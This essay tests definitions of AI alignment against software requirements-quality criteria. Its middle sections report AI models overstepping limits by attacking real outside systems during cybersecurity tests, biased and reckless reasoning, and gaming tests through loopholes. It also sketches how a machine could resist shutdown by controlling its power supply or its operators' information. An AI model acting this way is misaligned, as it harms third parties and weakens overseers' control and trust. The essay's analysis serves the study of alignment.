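# Software requirements-quality criteria applied to definitions of AI alignment

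## What makes a requirement good, and how has alignment been defined?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that determines what a system must do. Its practitioners find out what people need from a program, write it down, and revise the wording until a developer can build from it and a tester can check the result. Glinz (2020), in *Requirements Engineering I*, says the discipline aims to understand what people want and need from a system and to limit the risk of delivering one that does not provide it. The field has also drawn up lists of qualities that a written requirement should have. For example, it should have only one reading, and testers should be able to check whether the finished program meets it.

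AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, or at least try to. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in their survey, *AI Alignment*, that the field has no universally accepted definition of alignment. Still, each definition states, in a sentence or a short list, what an AI system should be like. Requirements do the same for ordinary programs, so one can test how far engineers' criteria for good requirements apply to definitions of alignment.

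### Requirements, and two ways of checking

*System Requirements Definition*, an article by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan in an online handbook for systems engineers, uses a coffee maker as its example. The user needs the machine to stop heating the water at the temperature they picked. The engineers rewrite that need as an obligation on the machine, using the customary verb "shall": the coffee maker shall stop heating at the selected brew temperature. Another requirement sets "Warm" at 96°C and "Hot" at 100°C, each plus or minus two degrees.

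Now suppose that a small program controls the heater. A requirement is a statement of something a system must do or be for its stakeholders to accept it, and here the stakeholders care about the water. The program has no direct contact with the water and can only read a number from a sensor and open or close a switch. The programmer also needs a specification, which describes what the machine itself must do to make the requirement true in its surroundings. Here, the machine must open the switch when the sensor reading reaches 96. This works only if the sensor is accurate and opening the switch cuts the current. Facts like these, which the specification relies on but the program does not control, are called domain assumptions.

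A stakeholder is anyone whose needs the system should serve or whom the system affects. The term is broader than "customer" or "user". The international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), includes maintainers, trainers, regulators and the people who dispose of the system at the end of its life. Regulators are stakeholders in the coffee maker too, since Katz and colleagues take its temperature values partly from consumer surveys and partly from safety regulations.

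Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. For example, a tester selects "Warm", puts a thermometer in the water, and looks for a reading between 94 and 98 degrees. Validation checks that the stated requirements are what the stakeholders need. If coffee drinkers wanted a much cooler setting, the machine could pass every thermometer test and still not meet their needs. A course at UC Irvine, which takes its definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarizes verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

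Engineers use the terms "verification" and "validation" for requirements as well as for finished systems. In ISO/IEC/IEEE terms, requirements verification examines whether the requirements are well formed, and requirements validation confirms that they define the system the stakeholders intended. Neither check needs a finished system, so the criteria can apply to the wording of a definition of alignment years before there is a system to test against it.

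### The eight criteria of IEEE 830

People still cite the list of criteria in IEEE 830, a recommended practice from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 1998), although Glinz calls the list outdated. IEEE 830 covers how to write a "software requirements specification", the document that gathers a program's requirements in one place. According to IEEE 830, a good specification is correct, unambiguous, complete, consistent, ranked, verifiable, modifiable and traceable, and there is a test for each of these criteria.

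A requirements document is correct if every requirement in it is one that the software shall meet. IEEE acknowledges that no tool or procedure can guarantee this. People can, however, compare the document with higher-level ones, such as the requirements of a larger system that the software belongs to, or ask the customer whether it reflects the actual need. Correctness is the criterion that involves validation, because a document could meet all the others and still describe a program that nobody wants.

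A requirements specification is unambiguous if every requirement in it has only one interpretation. At a minimum, IEEE requires a single term for each characteristic of the product, and a glossary entry for any term that could have several meanings. IEEE considers natural language "inherently ambiguous", so an independent reviewer should check the text for double meanings. Writing the requirements in a formal language also helps, because software can then detect many errors automatically. But formal languages take a long time to learn, and many non-technical users find them unintelligible. IEEE advises keeping the natural-language text alongside any formal notation. The people who write a requirements document and the people who use it often have different backgrounds, so a notation that helps the developer can confuse the customer.

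Completeness has the longest test. The document must contain all significant requirements on what the software does, its performance and its design constraints. It must define how the software responds to every realizable class of input in every realizable class of situation, and IEEE stresses that this includes invalid input. A designer who thought only about normal use would have left out the coffee maker's requirement that it shall refuse to brew if the container is not fully in place. The document must also define its terms and units of measure and label its figures and tables.

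Engineers rarely know everything at the start of a project, so they write "to be determined", or TBD, where a value is missing. A document containing a TBD is not complete by IEEE's test, but IEEE accepts that a TBD is sometimes necessary. It requires whoever leaves one to explain why the answer is not yet known and what has to happen to get it, and to name the person responsible and the deadline. Katz and colleagues add a second marker, "to be resolved", for a value that someone has chosen without much confidence. They recommend tracking all such markers as a measure of how mature the requirements are.

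IEEE considers a requirements document consistent if no subset of its requirements conflicts. Requirements can conflict over the characteristics of a thing, as when one makes all the lights green and another makes them all blue, or over actions, as when one has the program add two inputs and another has it multiply them. IEEE also counts differences in terminology, so a document that calls the same request for input a "prompt" on one page and a "cue" on another is inconsistent even if nothing else in it conflicts. Consistency covers only conflicts within the document, and disagreement with a higher-level document counts as a failure of correctness.

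A requirements document is ranked if each requirement is marked for importance or stability. Importance has three grades. A requirement is essential if the software is unacceptable without it, conditional if it would improve the software but isn't needed for the software to be acceptable, and optional if it may or may not be worth having. Stability refers to how many changes people expect to a requirement. IEEE favors ranking partly because it makes customers think harder about each requirement, which often brings out assumptions they had not voiced.

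Verifiability is the most demanding criterion. A requirement is verifiable if some finite, cost-effective process exists by which a person or a machine can check that the software meets it. IEEE rejects "works well", "good human interface" and "shall usually happen" because nobody can define "well", "good" or "usually". It also rejects the requirement that a program shall never enter an infinite loop. That requirement is clear, but testing it is theoretically impossible, since a program that has run for a week without getting stuck may get stuck in the next minute. IEEE notes that ambiguous requirements are generally not verifiable, and this example shows that an unambiguous requirement can be unverifiable too.

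IEEE's example of a verifiable requirement is that the program shall produce its output within 20 seconds of a certain event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds 100% of the time. It can be verified because its terms are concrete and its quantities measurable. Arguably, "100% of the time" has the same weakness as the infinite loop example, because no finite number of tests can rule out a later slow response. IEEE does not discuss this. It does say that if nobody can devise a method for checking a requirement, the writers should remove or revise it.

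The two remaining criteria concern how people revise and use the document after its first draft. A requirements document is modifiable if its structure and style let people change requirements easily, completely and consistently. It should be sensibly organised and cross-referenced, state each requirement separately, and not repeat requirements, since an editor may update one copy and forget the other. The document is traceable if the origin of each requirement is clear and later documents can refer to that requirement. Backward traceability depends on each requirement naming its source in earlier documents. Forward traceability depends on each having a unique name or number, so that when a programmer changes the code years later, someone can work out which requirements the change might affect.

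### What came after IEEE 830

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2011), superseded IEEE 830. Its second edition is the 2018 text with the broad list of stakeholders, and a committee is now reviewing a draft of the third. The 2018 edition treats the characteristics of an individual requirement and those of a set of requirements under separate headings, whereas IEEE 830 has one list for the whole document.

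The guide from INCOSE (2023), the International Council on Systems Engineering, also separates the criteria for a single requirement from those for a set. A single requirement should be necessary, appropriate to its level of detail, unambiguous, complete, singular (one thing per statement), feasible, verifiable, and correct, and it should follow an approved pattern or style. A set of requirements should be complete, consistent, feasible, comprehensible, correct, and able to be validated. Some qualities appear on both lists with different meanings. A single requirement is complete if it describes well enough what it takes to meet the need behind it, while a set is complete if it can stand alone without other sets. Consistency appears only on the list for sets because INCOSE treats it as a relation between requirements.

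Feasibility is not among IEEE's eight criteria. A requirement is feasible if someone can realize it within constraints such as cost, time, technology, law, ethics and safety, with acceptable risk. INCOSE also refers to people in criteria that IEEE states more impersonally. A requirement is unambiguous if all the intended audiences can interpret it in only one way, and it is verifiable if its wording allows verification "to the approving authority's satisfaction". Verifiability therefore depends on who the authority is, and two authorities might disagree about the same requirement.

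INCOSE backs its criteria with 42 rules of writing. One is to avoid vague adjectives such as "sufficient", "reasonable", "significant" and "appropriate". Another is to avoid absolutes that nobody can achieve, such as "always", "never" and 100% reliability. Together, these rules leave fairly little room between wording that is too vague and wording that is too absolute. The standards themselves use some of the vague adjectives. "Appropriate" is one of INCOSE's own criteria, and IEEE's test for completeness calls for all "significant" requirements. This is not a contradiction, because the rules apply to requirements and not to guides about requirements, but it suggests that applying the criteria takes some judgment, even for a product as simple as a coffee maker.

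### Definitions of alignment

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed what is probably the simplest definition to state: an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He restated it on the podcast AXRP (2021) under the more specific name "intent alignment". His stereotypical bad case there is an AI working at cross purposes to humanity, wanting a great many paperclips in the long run while humanity wants human flourishing.

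The key word in this intent definition is "trying". Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who does their best for an employer. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or not know enough to foresee a bad side effect, and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns the assistant's motives and not their knowledge or ability. For example, an assistant might buy apples because they believe the employer likes them, when the employer in fact prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the assistant was trying to do what the employer wants, whatever that might be. An aligned AI would also try to find out what the person wants, which includes judging whether a question is worth the interruption. Christiano treats working out which goals are the right ones as a separate problem from getting an AI to try to do the right thing.

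An older definition comes from a report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or "aligned" for short, if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Unlike Christiano's definition, this one does not refer to a person whose wishes count, and it covers only systems smarter than people. Soares and Fallenstein set out three challenges: creating an agent that will reliably pursue the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent will cooperate with its programmers as they improve a design whose first version will inevitably contain mistakes. They add that even if a system seems to meet these challenges, confidence that it is aligned also requires a theoretical understanding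 of why that confidence is justified.

Ji and colleagues define the aim of alignment as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". They break this aim down into four principles, in no particular order, which they abbreviate as RICE.

Robustness means that the system works reliably across diverse situations and under attack. For example, a robust language model that should refuse harmful requests still refuses them when a user writes a prompt designed to trick it. Interpretability means that people can understand the system's decisions and intentions, and that its reasoning is truthful and unconcealed. Researchers might achieve this by making the system honest or by building tools for looking inside the neural network. Controllability means that people can direct the system and intervene when they need to. It includes corrigibility, which means that the system does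 not resist when people shut it down or change its objectives. Ethicality means that the system adheres to global moral standards and respects the values of human society. For Ji and colleagues, this includes avoiding bias against particular groups and harm to individuals. They describe the four principles as intermediate objectives for achieving alignment.

AI companies also publish behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which state how their models should behave.

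### Reading a definition as a requirement

A definition says what a word means but doesn't require anything. To test a definition of alignment as a requirement, one substitutes it for "aligned" in the sentence "the system shall be aligned". Christiano's definition gives "the system shall try to do what its operator wants". The 2014 definition gives "the system shall reliably pursue beneficial goals". The survey's gives "the system shall behave in line with human intentions and values", or four separate requirements, one for each principle. One then asks what a tester would have to observe to conclude that the system meets the requirement, in which situations, and who would decide doubtful cases.

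Katz and colleagues warn that producing a requirement takes more than changing the subject of a statement of need. Engineers have to analyse what the system must do to meet the need, and one need may turn into several requirements with measurable performance criteria. "The system shall be aligned" still only states a need, like the coffee drinker's request for a machine that stops heating in time, and lacks a measurable criterion such as 96 degrees.

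INCOSE's distinction between single requirements and sets of requirements applies to definitions of alignment. The intent definition and the 2014 definition are one sentence each, so each can be judged on whether it has a single reading and whether anyone could verify it. The four principles form a small set and a company's behaviour specification forms a large one, so both can also be checked for conflicts between requirements.

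What a tester has to check depends on which definition of alignment is used as the requirement. Suppose a tester sends an AI shopping assistant out for fruit, and it buys apples when its operator wanted oranges. Under "the system shall try to do what its operator wants", the tester cannot yet record a failure, because the purchase might have been an honest mistake. The tester first has to find out what the assistant was trying to do. Under "the system shall behave in line with human intentions and values", the purchase counts against the assistant whatever it was trying to do. Under "the system shall reliably pursue beneficial goals", the test applies only if the assistant is smarter than a human. If it is, the tester needs to know what goal the purchase served and how many such mistakes "reliably" allows.

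## Is defining alignment a requirements problem?

Testing a definition of alignment as a requirement makes sense only if alignment is at least partly a requirements engineering problem. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) argue in *Superintelligence Safety* that it is, and they believed they were the first to point this out.

Kaindl and Ferdigg start from two familiar stories. In the first, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his wish came true. In the second, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It earns money and builds factories. Then it works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it stops them and eventually turns the whole world into paperclips. Kaindl and Ferdigg see both stories as examples of a requirement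 not specified precisely enough, and they name ambiguity and incompleteness as the usual causes of such problems.

Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold is unambiguous by IEEE's criteria, because "everything" has one reading. It is also verifiable, since a tester could hand him a few objects and see whether they turn to gold. But the wish fails IEEE's correctness criterion, because it has no exception for food and so does not describe what Midas needed. This is a validation error, and wording the same wish more exactly would not have fixed it.

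### Symbols and the world

Formal notation is the usual remedy for ambiguity, and Kaindl and Ferdigg would choose it for a superintelligence, though they don't expect it to be enough. Logic can specify how the symbol "Paperclip" relates to other symbols, but somebody still has to say which objects in the world are paperclips, and a superintelligence could "misunderstand" the requirement at that point.

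Requirements engineers call the missing link a designation, which *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page, defines as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde considers designations essential if different people are to interpret a formal statement in the same way, but says engineers often neglect them. Because designations are informal, they reintroduce the ambiguity of natural language into formal statements. A drawing and a few measurements would probably be enough to define "paperclip", but it is much harder to say which objects or events "beneficial" refers to.

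Kaindl and Ferdigg are more pessimistic about incomplete requirements, which people also complain about in ordinary software projects. They see no general solution in current requirements engineering. They tentatively conclude that it may not be possible to specify requirements "perfectly" to a superintelligence, and add that a malevolent one might ignore even a perfect specification.

### What the specification has to prove

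The comparison becomes more exact with a formula that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997:

K, S ⊢ R

K stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements. The symbol ⊢ means that one can prove the right side from the left. For the coffee maker, S (the switch opens at a reading of 96) proves R (the water stops heating in time) only if K includes the assumptions that the sensor is accurate and the switch works.

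K also contains assumptions that nobody thought to write down. In Mexico City, water boils at about 93 degrees, so the reading never reaches 96 and the switch never opens. The program meets its specification while the water boils away. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" for requirements, rather than the most important thing.

In van Lamsweerde's example of a car's automatic handbrake, the requirement is that the handbrake shall be released if the engine speed physically rises. The specification covers only the variables the controller can read and set. If the engine-speed variable is "up", the brake variable shall be "off". But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a designer who assumed that rising speed means the driver wants to leave would build a brake that could release while the driver wants to stay parked. For this reason, van Lamsweerde includes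 the air conditioning in the study of the brake, although the two seem unrelated.

*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) quotes the conditions under which Zave and Jackson consider requirements engineering finished. The customer has accepted every requirement, and the full set of requirements (R) expresses everything the customer wants from the project. Someone has checked that every domain assumption (K) is true. The specification (S) does not constrain the environment, refer to the future or mention anything that the machine and the environment do not share. There is a proof that R follows from K and S, and another that K and S are consistent. The last condition is necessary because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a specification that had a heater both on and off would formally satisfy every requirement.

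Zave and Jackson describe the checks on R and K as informal, so even in this strict version, the proof is only as reliable as people's judgment about what they want and what the world is like.

### Preferences, and machines with goals

The strict formula treats every requirement as compulsory and every conclusion as final. In 2008 Jureta and two colleagues proposed a looser version, which Kaindl and Ferdigg simplify as:

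K, P |~ G, Q, A

Here K still stands for the domain assumptions. P stands for plans, which replace the specification, and G for goals. Q covers measurable limits on quality, and also softgoals, which have no clear-cut test of satisfaction. A stands for stakeholders' attitudes, meaning what they favour, what they would merely like, and which of two things they prefer. The new symbol |~ marks a conclusion that holds until further information defeats it. For example, an engineer can conclude that the coffee maker will work, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that the kitchen is in Mexico City.

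Preferences change what it takes to solve the requirements problem. Jureta shows that one can check whether a specification meets its compulsory requirements by looking at that specification alone, but checking whether it satisfies as many optional requirements as possible means comparing it with the alternatives. For alignment, this means "is this model aligned?" is a different kind of question from "is this the best-aligned model we could have built?", which nobody can answer by examining a single model.

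Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, objects to systems that trade requirements off against each other while they run. In his view, options and preferences help people choose a set of requirements beforehand, but every requirement in the chosen set is equally binding. If an engineer builds a system for one of two acceptable goals, reaching only the other does not count as success. An AI agent built on this principle could not decide halfway through a task that finishing it matters more than staying within its permissions.

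Kaindl and Ferdigg want a different extension of the formula, one that covers the system's own goals. The existing formula includes only stakeholders' goals. That was fine for conventional software, which has no goals of its own, but they assume that a superintelligence will form goals while it runs. They call for a new formula that would include both sets of goals, require them to be aligned, and allow for the system changing its own goals, but they do not write one.

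In Zave and Jackson's scheme, a requirement describes the environment, and a specification describes what the machine and environment share, such as a sensor reading. Christiano defines alignment by what a machine is trying to do, which is neither of these, so his definition has no place in the scheme. Ji and colleagues' definition fits more easily because it concerns behaviour, which people can observe from outside.

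### A false assumption in Anthropic's tests

A failure that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows what the formula can and can't explain. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find hidden information. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, the machines had a live connection. A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems, and Anthropic later found a fourth.

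In the formula, R was that the exercise should measure the model's skill without harming anyone outside it. S was that the model should look for the hidden information by any route. K was that every system within the model's reach belonged to the exercise. S would have been harmless if K had been true, but K was false, so the same behaviour damaged outsiders.

Van Lamsweerde calls an assumption like this an expectation, because it depends on somebody outside the machine doing their part, and he warns that expectations may need specific measures to enforce them. Someone has to seal off a network, whereas the boiling point of water in Mexico City doesn't depend on what anyone does. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet connection before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

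In July the company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software and machines around the model. This attributes the incidents almost entirely to K. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, still treats the faulty configuration as the proximate cause but also finds two failures in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

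The worst case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the model just before it committed to its most harmful plan and gave it stronger signs that the systems were real. It then mentioned that they might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went outside the exercise about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when it received an explicit notice that it was dealing with the public internet.

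The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, and it has engaged the evaluation organisation METR to investigate independently. Still, there are good reasons to prefer the September verdict to the July one. It is less flattering to Anthropic, and it rests partly on experiments that do not depend on the models' self-reports.

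Unlike a coffee maker, which cannot notice that it is in Mexico City, a language model can notice that what its developers told it about its environment (K) is false. They can therefore reasonably require it to stop when the evidence contradicts K. None of the instructions contained such a rule or specified which systems were off limits, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. But when its researchers inserted such a statement into Mythos 5's run, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Leaving out the statement was a familiar requirements problem, but getting the model to keep obeying it was a different kind of problem.

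### A machine that nobody wrote

Programmers write ordinary software to satisfy a specification, but developers train a model on data because they cannot describe the task well enough to program it. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (Lavazza and Morasca, 2021) rewrites the formula for such systems, using the example of a program that classifies tumours from scans. If doctors could state exactly how the features of a scan relate to the features of a tumour, nobody would need to train a model. Because the training scans are a small part of all possible scans, the model will get some wrong. In ordinary software, a failure like this is a mistake in the specification or the code, but in a trained model some failures are unavoidable even if everyone did their job.

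Lavazza and Morasca respond by changing the requirement. Developers can require the program to perform as well as a good physician, rather than to answer correctly every time, and measure whether it does. They add that developers of ordinary software rarely prove formally that a program meets its specification, and rely on testing and inspection. So the formula can still serve as an argument about what has to be true, even if nobody proves it. Changing the requirement works less well for alignment, because good average performance offers little reassurance if the rare failures are catastrophic.

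Training data can also teach a model a false assumption. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That conclusion was generally correct during training.

*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) argues that nobody can completely specify a language-model agent in advance, because requests such as "prepare for a business trip" leave too much out. It proposes completing the specification when the agent is used, by supplying company policies and other local knowledge, and then checking what changed in the world after each action. This would address the kind of failure Anthropic found, in which a system acts on an unverified assumption. The paper supports the method with two worked scenarios but no measurements, so how well it works is still unknown.

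### A machine that looks for loopholes

Unlike a coffee maker, a trained model sometimes looks for ways around its requirements. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to search Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model recognized a constraint and reasoned its way around it. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check something, and in 13% it found a loophole that technically complied with the rules.

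Requirements engineers have experience with people who look for loopholes, because attackers look for them in ordinary software. Van Lamsweerde notes that writing security requirements involves analysing possible threats so that countermeasures can be prepared. One technique adapts the use case, which describes how someone gets a system to do something useful, into a misuse case, which describes how someone might get it to do harm. Engineers can then add a requirement to prevent that harm. Another technique starts from anti-goals, the things an attacker wants. Engineers negate one of the system's goals and ask what an attacker would need to bring that about.

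One design goal for Bostrom's paperclip maker is that people can always switch it off, and the corresponding anti-goal is that nobody can. The machine could achieve the anti-goal if, for example, it controlled its own power supply or its operators believed that nothing was wrong. This suggests requiring that the machine not control its power supply and that the operators have a source of information it cannot alter.

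Misuse-case analysis partly answers the charge that requirements engineering assumes a cooperative machine. Security engineers usually imagine an attacker outside the system and rely on the system to resist, but in alignment the system itself may be the attacker. The analysis also covers only the misuse that somebody thought of. For example, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. It added one to its tests only after an incident.

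### A machine with its own aims

Agent-oriented methods partly address the problem of systems with goals. Kaindl and Ferdigg discuss Tropos, a method for designing software made up of agents. Engineers break the stakeholders' goals into smaller ones and assign these to the agents. If they do this correctly, the goals assigned at design time match the stakeholders' goals, but goals that a system forms later may not.

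Kaindl and Ferdigg are more confident about limiting what a system can do than about giving it the right goals. Following Bostrom, they call the first capability control, which includes confining a system or shutting it down when it does something dangerous, and the second motivation selection. They think existing requirements methods are probably good enough for capability control, because engineers can write each measure as a constraint, but motivation selection seems to them to go beyond current theory. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, so these don't settle whether Kaindl and Ferdigg are right, though they do show that a system can cause serious harm without such goals.

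### No second release

According to Jureta, the standard view in requirements engineering is that requirements start out incomplete and inconsistent and improve a little with each step. This assumes that people survive the early mistakes and can still correct them. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020) warn that a system may become superintelligent suddenly, "and then it may be too late". They also doubt that established safety standards would help enough, because these focus on functions that fail, and a superintelligence could be dangerous even if every function worked.

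Some ordinary software also has to work the first time. Lavazza and Morasca trace the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket to an inadequate description of how fast it might travel horizontally, which is a false domain assumption. Engineers could correct the description for the next rocket, but no update could save that one. Kaindl and Ferdigg argue that developers should define and implement safety requirements for AI systems before any of them becomes superintelligent. In 2020 they were preparing questionnaires to ask people of different ages, occupations and educational backgrounds what they would want from such a system.

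Chopra argues that it is worth monitoring whether a system still meets its requirements after release, because domain assumptions can change once it is in use. Anthropic now does something similar for an assumption that failed. Its monitors halt a test or training run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Such monitoring is useful only while people can still stop the system.

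## Can a definition of alignment have only one reading?

The intent definition is a good test case for ambiguity because it is short and carefully worded. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) writes that an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

Some of this wording prevents misunderstanding. "What H wants it to do" is narrower than "what H wants". A student may want an essay finished without wanting the AI to write it, and an AI that follows the definition would leave the writing to the student. The meaning of the other words is less settled.

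### Whose wants, and which ones

The definition has to specify who H is. For a chatbot, H could be the user, the developer, or the many people who never use it but are affected by it. These groups can want different things. If a user asks for twenty fake restaurant reviews, the developer may have forbidden them, and people looking for somewhere to eat would rather not be misled. The word "operator" suggests the user or the developer. But when Christiano restated the definition on AXRP, he moved within a few sentences from what "you" want to what "we" want, and then to an AI at cross purposes with humanity. That is natural in conversation, but a requirement worded this way would refer to three different stakeholders.

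Researchers often leave open whose values an AI should follow. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 commonly cited papers on value alignment and found that 91% did not refer to any specific group. One exception they quote is OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 with human feedback, where OpenAI acknowledges that the training aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly its labelers and researchers, and not with "human values" more broadly.

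"Wants" is ambiguous too. It could mean what people say they want, what their choices show, or what they would endorse after thinking it over. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who used to go on social media for entertainment and now wants to protect their mental health by clicking more carefully. If they still click out of habit, a recommender that learns from clicks will keep recommending what they used to want.

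McKinlay and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a program estimated people's values from their choices and from the reasons they gave. Using both worked only slightly better than using the reasons alone. The researchers tentatively suggest that the values behind people's choices may differ from the values people report.

Technical papers tend to make choices without discussing the alternatives. Of the papers that Smart and colleagues read, 82% used preferences in place of values. Typically, a person or another model picked the better of two answers, and the researchers trained the system on those picks.

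### De dicto and de re

The definition has another ambiguity, which philosophers describe with the Latin terms *de dicto* and *de re*. Suppose Maria orders the Rioja, but the waiter mishears and sets off with the Merlot. He is trying to bring her the wine she ordered in the *de dicto* sense, because that is how he would describe his own aim, but not in the *de re* sense, because the wine she ordered is the Rioja.

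Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so he counts the assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges as aligned. On the *de re* reading, that assistant fails. Now take an assistant that buys oranges only because the growers pay it a commission, for a person who happens to like oranges. It passes *de re* because it is trying to do what the person wants, but fails *de dicto* because it doesn't care what the person wants. Most people would probably rather employ the assistant that bought apples, which is a point in favour of Christiano's choice.

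He considers the *de re* reading defensible but likes it less because it brings in many more problems, which he thinks are much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

### Eighteen readings

Three candidates for H, three kinds of want and two ways of aiming at them give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 readings. A finer division of H would give more, since a company that builds a product on someone else's model is neither the model's user nor its developer. Christiano's clarification rules out the *de re* readings, which leaves nine.

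Those nine readings can still require opposite actions. Suppose someone trying to quit gambling asks an assistant at midnight to reinstall a betting app, and would be glad in the morning if it had refused. On both relevant readings, H is the user and the assistant aims *de dicto* at what the user wants. The assistant must reinstall the app if "wants" means stated wants, but must decline if it means wants the user would endorse on reflection.

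The reflective reading may itself be read in two ways, depending on whether the user is reflecting on the betting app or on what kind of assistant to have. A user reflecting on the kind of assistant might prefer one that does as it is told, even at midnight.

### What counts as trying

"Trying" has a plain enough meaning for a waiter, but Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention", "incentive" or "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it would be a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever objective its training optimized, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that people have an incentive to maximize it. One could instead judge what a system is trying to do by the reasons in its written reasoning, or by whichever goal best predicts its behaviour across many situations. These two methods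 can give different answers, which would multiply the eighteen readings again.

Whether Claude Mythos 5 was aligned under the intent definition when it attacked outside systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises depends on what "trying" means. One reader could say that the model was trying to do what Anthropic wanted but was mistaken about the facts. Another could say that an assistant that was really trying would have heeded the evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's findings of biased reasoning and recklessness don't settle the question, because the two readers disagree about what "trying" means, not about what the model did.

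### One name for several projects

The literature as a whole is no more precise than this one definition. McKinlay and colleagues searched a database of academic papers published up to November 2023 and analysed 172 papers on value alignment, 85 of them in full. Researchers broadly agreed on the idea, but their definitions varied and were often shallow, and some papers gave none. Many papers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. McKinlay and colleagues instead treat values as general and abstract, goals as what people form from their values in a particular context, and preferences as priorities among options. For example, someone might value health, have the goal of running ten kilometres by spring, and prefer running in the morning.

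One person did the coding, so other readers might have sorted the material differently. But the screening favoured papers that attempted a definition, so the wider literature is probably vaguer than the review suggests. This is consistent with Smart and colleagues' finding that 79% of the papers they examined neither defined nor described values.

The review's own definition also fails the single-reading test. Its abstract and discussion define value alignment as an ongoing process, but its conclusion defines it as "a complex, interdisciplinary topic". McKinlay and colleagues note that researchers usually make up their own test scenarios, which makes it hard to compare methods. They suggest that one likely reason is confusion over definitions, because researchers can't tell whether another team's scenario fits their own idea of alignment.

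*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that the single term "AI alignment" covers competing technical priorities. Alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word should be able to say what has to be aligned and what properties it must have. The paper describes three common ideals that differ on these points.

"Task reliability" concerns whether a system behaves on its tasks as its developers intend. Jha and colleagues define an AI as aligned in this sense if it "does that which we want it to do". This is nearly the intent definition without the word "trying", so every incompetent answer counts as misalignment. "Social judiciousness" concerns the system together with the society that uses it, and a system fails if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends. "Takeover avoidance" concerns what very capable future systems will optimize for, with the worry that they will pursue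 harmful aims and resist human control.

A recommender that maximizes clicks as its designers intended succeeds at task reliability, but if it makes people addicted, it fails at social judiciousness. Making a language model less prone to state falsehoods helps social judiciousness because the model spreads less misinformation. People who worry about takeover may object that the same work makes the model more competent, and therefore possibly better at scheming against its overseers.

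These arguments are mostly about what could happen. Jha and colleagues accept that some measures, such as filtering training data, may serve several ideals at once, and they list the link between fewer falsehoods and better scheming as a question for future research. Their claim that no single ideal can unify the others if a measure can advance one and set back another doesn't follow, because speed and quietness can conflict in a coffee maker and still belong to one idea of a good coffee maker. Their stronger evidence is that the ideals concern different objects, such as a social media feed in use today and the aims of a future superintelligence, which are not parts of one product. The distinction matters in requirements engineering because conflicts within one requirement call for a compromise, but different requirements that share a name need separate names.

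Jha and colleagues propose that researchers say what they are aligning and to what, and use qualified terms such as "preference alignment" for the stand-ins they study in today's models. They also propose that researchers acknowledge disagreements about method, keep policy aims separate from scientific distinctions, and explain the different meanings of "alignment" to policymakers.

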